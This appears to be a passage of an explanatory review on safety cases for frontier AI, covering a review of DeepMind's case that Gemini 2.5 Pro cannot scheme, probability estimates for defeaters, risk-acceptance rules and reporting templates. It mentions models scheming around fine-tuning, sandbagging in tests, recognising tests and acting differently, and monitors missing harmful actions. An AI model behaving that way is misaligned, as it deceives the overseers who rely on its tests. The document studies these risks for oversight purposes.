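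The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber argument would hold. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including those for the concerns that cyber risks may outpace monitoring (71%) and that developers have incentives not to shut a model down (67%). The panel gave 19% to the eighth concern, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. When Barrett and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times, the estimates had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

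They count this consistency as an advantage, but it shows only that the same model tends to give the same answer. Fifty instances of one model probably share its blind spots whatever roles they play, much as the two AI judges in Yang's experiment often missed the same actions. The seven high estimates are also too close together to show which defeater the developer should address first. Barrett and colleagues think a mixed panel of people and models would work better.

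They conclude that quantifying confidence is difficult but attempting it can improve a safety case. They leave open whether any practical method could reach the level of confidence needed for catastrophic risks.

### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

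*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found in about four person-months. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft. The reviewers checked the scope and logic of the case, independently worked out ways severe harm could occur, assessed the test evidence and wrote three arguments against the conclusion.

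The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for publishing its tests, but they could not tell what the main claim covered. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case also covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research.

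The reviewers also challenged the idea that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both cases were accidents in which nobody hid anything, whereas DeepMind's claim concerned deliberate action by a model. Still, they show that a single bad change can get past ordinary oversight, so a hostile model might need less stealth than DeepMind assumed.

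#### How much the tests confirmed

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more expected if it were true than if it were false. This is the question a likelihood ratio answers, but they decided against giving numbers. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, several tests overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. They used verbal categories instead:

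| Ability | Claim about the tests | Claim about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Moderate confirmation that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Weak confirmation that it lacks such stealth in use |
| Situational awareness | Moderate confirmation that it does not reliably show the behaviours tested | Weak confirmation that it lacks basic awareness in use |

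The evidence is weaker for deployment because a model may have different tools or more accumulated information there, or may have a reason to underperform in tests. The reviewers noted that DeepMind had not proved that Gemini wasn't sandbagging in this way. Requiring proof is probably unreasonable, but a positive control for stealth would have made Gemini's failures stronger evidence.

DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself but said that the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks, but DeepMind had neither quantified those risks nor explained why they were acceptable. It also gave no overall level of confidence. The reviewers did not calculate one because they think such a figure is most useful once the logic is sound and the defeaters have been dealt with.

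The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a high-stakes deployment decision, which may be harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. One of the reviewers, Bloomfield, had also helped create the method they applied. They describe the gaps as typical of the field.

Their broadest objection was that tests of a finished model can't justify deployment without evidence about how the developer built and runs it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a similar criticism of frontier AI safety cases in general. They argue that a system in aviation is safe to use because engineers reduced its dangers throughout development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. The comparison is fair, but aircraft engineers know far more about which design choices prevent crashes than AI developers know about which training choices prevent scheming. AI safety cases therefore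 have to rely more on tests than safety engineers would like.

### Does one overall probability help?

Decision-makers often want a single number. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) defends quantification as a way to manage complex arguments, and proposes combining degrees of belief through a network of linked claims. Barrett and colleagues add that a number could help a developer find the most damaging doubts, compare two versions of an argument and decide when the argument needs no more work. Anyone who approves a release is also acting as if the probability of disaster were low enough. Stating that probability makes it easier for others to challenge.

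Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who write and review safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one a positive view. Several doubted that anyone could reduce the varied evidence behind a claim to a single reliable number. An earlier study by Graydon and Holloway found that some methods gave implausible results and that their supporters usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. Even Bloomfield and Rushby think the absolute values from their own method mean little, and recommend using them mainly to compare arguments.

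*Safe AI* (2022) describes a qualitative alternative, which is to raise confidence by eliminating sources of doubt one at a time. The assessor can then report, for example, that seven of nine known doubts have been resolved. This avoids invented probabilities, but a count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. It also favors a developer who identified only seven doubts and can report resolving all of them.

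A single probability seems useful inside a company, where people can see how it changes when they alter an assumption. In a public statement it is more likely to mislead, because readers can easily mistake it for a measurement. For developers who want to make a probabilistic claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest instead putting the probability in the claim itself, such as "the chance of harm above a stated size is no more than 1% a year", and then arguing for that figure explicitly, with its own evidence and defeaters.

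### Who decides what is acceptable

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must describe and justify their criteria for accepting a risk, including the risk tiers they define, and outline the safeguards each tier requires. They must also estimate when their models will reach a higher tier and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate, which can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

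Before putting a model on the market, a company must identify the model's risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. The code also recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not allow a complete assessment. This fits the policy that safety must be shown, but the company drafts the criteria that its model has to meet.

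OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the European code and a Californian law. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm, applies "appropriate safety margins" and makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. It does not deploy a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level. The framework's rules for accepting risk don't specify an acceptable probability or the size of a margin, so an outsider can't check whether a particular decision followed them.

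The framework is more useful for identifying when a conclusion stops being valid. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that justification. A clean test result has no such list, and readers may keep citing it long after the model has changed.

OpenAI's threshold is 50 deaths, the reviewers' minimum is 100, and Buhl and colleagues used 1,000 in their illustration. Two developers could therefore both claim an acceptable risk of "severe harm" and mean quite different levels of harm.

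### What developers report

The nine documents in Kaur's preliminary review came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and range from the 2023 reports on GPT-4 and Llama 2 to the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Kaur does not identify the one result that came with exact counts of both failures and trials, but it could be Claude 2's four bad prompts out of 328. The review stops in May 2025, so it can't show whether reporting has improved in the newest system cards.

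Newer evidence on general disclosure isn't encouraging. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers scored an average of 40 out of 100. They consider Anthropic's disclosure for Claude Mythos Preview the most cooperative currently available. Anthropic released the model in April 2026 with a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside organisations evaluated it. Even so, key parts of the risk assessment remain redacted, and outsiders can't reproduce the results on which its safety claims depend.

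Many conclusions in such documents are verbal ratings. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example "Model poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation" and note that the method behind such claims is usually vague. The developer in the running example could call a failure rate of 0.11% low, but might hesitate to call the equivalent 11,000 failures a day low.

A verbal rating can still be better than a number when nobody has measured the risk. The reviewers' "weak confirmation" is verbal too, but they explained which claim it applied to, what they had compared and why they hadn't used numbers. A rating of "low" needs at least a definition of the scale, the evidence behind the rating and the result that would have led to "moderate".

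### A reporting template

Kaur proposes a 22-field form for developers to complete for each kind of harm before using a clean test in a safety case. The fields include exact counts, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between those responses, the success rate on a positive control, and how often the test would wrongly flag an acceptable model. She says developers already have the data they need, which is true of the counts but less true of the last of these.

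Her form also requires two bounds, one from the raw counts and one from a model of related trials. In the running example these are 0.030% and 0.055%, before adjusting for failures the grader missed. Kaur advises against the shortcut used to get 0.11%, but that figure is more cautious, so the developer can keep it if they explain where it came from.

A residual-risk statement needs more than the results of one test. The following template adds the exposure, the safeguards and the decision:

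| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| Decision | What the company proposes to do, and how much risk would make it refuse |
| Event and trial unit | What counts as a failure, and whether one trial is a response, a prompt or a whole attack |
| Counts | Exact failures and trials, responses per prompt, and all other tests of the same claim |
| Bound | The upper limit, its confidence level and the adjustment for related trials |
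| Detection | The share of failures the grader catches, and the result on a positive control |
| Use | How the test prompts compare with real requests, and the expected number of uses |
| Safeguards | Miss and false alarm rates, the cases behind them, and any test of the safeguards together |
| Open doubts | Known defeaters and unmeasured risks, with the reason for accepting each |
| Acceptance | The person who accepts the risk, and any objections from advisers |
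| Expiry | An end date, and events that void the statement sooner |

The person who accepts the risk also has to understand the statement. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers write a short case that they understand enough to decide. Decision-makers would have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and list what they don't understand. The proposal includes tests of these abilities, but nobody has yet tried them on a real decision-maker.

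Developers can't publish everything in the template, since some test prompts would help attackers. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest letting approved reviewers see this material in confidence. They argue that if that is impossible, the developer may mention the result as background but shouldn't use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold.

### Two statements for the running example

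The developer wants to let its model run code in up to 1,000 uses a day for 30 days. A weak statement might read:

> In extensive testing, our model gave no harmful cyber assistance in 10,000 responses. Our monitoring system catches 90% of harmful activity. We are 95% confident that the remaining risk is low.

The first two sentences use the developer's own results and would probably reassure a casual reader. But the statement leaves out that there were only 500 prompts, that the grader misses one failure in five, and that staff wrote the cases used to set the monitor's threshold. It also takes the 95% confidence level of the procedure for calculating a bound and presents it as a degree of belief that an undefined word applies. Finally, the tests involved written answers, while the decision is about running code.

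A sound statement needs an acceptance criterion. Suppose the company decides that it would tolerate an average of at most one failure a day among uses that run code, or one in 1,000. It could then write:

> **Decision.** In a new 30-day trial, the company will let the model run code in at most 1,000 uses a day. All other uses, about 10 million a day, will receive only written answers. A failure is usable help in breaking into a computer system, or an attempt by the model to break in itself. **Written answers.** An automated grader found no failures in 10,000 responses, 20 to each of 500 prompts written by staff. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.11% per response, or 11,000 failures a day if every request resembled the prompts. This assumes that the grader catches 80% of every important kind of failure, that answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, and that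 the prompts represent real requests. Without the assumption about correlation, the bound is 0.75%. Nobody has verified that the prompts are representative. A separate estimate, which is not a bound, is 0.0025%, or 250 failures a day. An earlier 30-day trial recorded no failures in 3 million real responses, but attackers may not have taken part. **Running code.** These results do not apply to a model that can run code, and the company has no bound on its failure rate. The model completed six of 50 break-in tasks. Its true success rate could be as high as 22%, so the company treats its 20% danger threshold as crossed. In the worst case, all 1,000 uses a day could be failures. **Monitor.** The monitor will check every use that runs code and suspend the session if it raises an alarm. It missed nine of 99 harmful cases written by staff. For similar cases, the expected miss rate is 10%, with a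 95% upper confidence bound of about 15%. The company is at least 90% confident that this bound and the 0.11% bound both hold, if their assumptions are correct. It has not multiplied them, because it has not tested the model's refusals and the monitor together. Staff will also read every use that runs code on the same day, though some harm could occur before they do. **Unmeasured risks.** The company does not know how well the monitor detects attacks unlike the 99 cases, whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the tests, or how often a failure would lead to a real break-in. **Acceptance.** The company has not shown that the model meets the limit of one failure a day, and the new trial is meant to find out whether it does. The chief executive accepts the risk of running the trial and has attached the safety team's written objections. **Expiry.** This statement expires after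 30 days. It is void sooner if the company changes the model, its tools, the monitor or the daily limit; if the running test of the failure rate raises an alarm; if the model breaks into a real system; if a working jailbreak becomes public; or if new evidence contradicts an assumption above.

This version lets a reader who disagrees point to a particular assumption, and it does not claim that the model is safe. For example, a reader who thinks a correlation of 0.1 is too low can use 0.75% instead, and one who distrusts the 99 cases can ignore the monitor's miss rate and ask whether a limit of 1,000 uses a day and same-day reading protect enough. The chief executive might still be wrong to approve the trial, but could not later claim that the statement hid the lack of a bound.

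A run of 3,327 uses without a failure, which would take less than four days of the trial, would show that the model meets the company's limit of one failure in 1,000 uses. In a full release with 10 million uses a day, however, that limit would allow 10,000 failures a day. Showing that a full release would average no more than one failure a day would take about 30 million uses without a failure, or 82 years at 1,000 uses a day.
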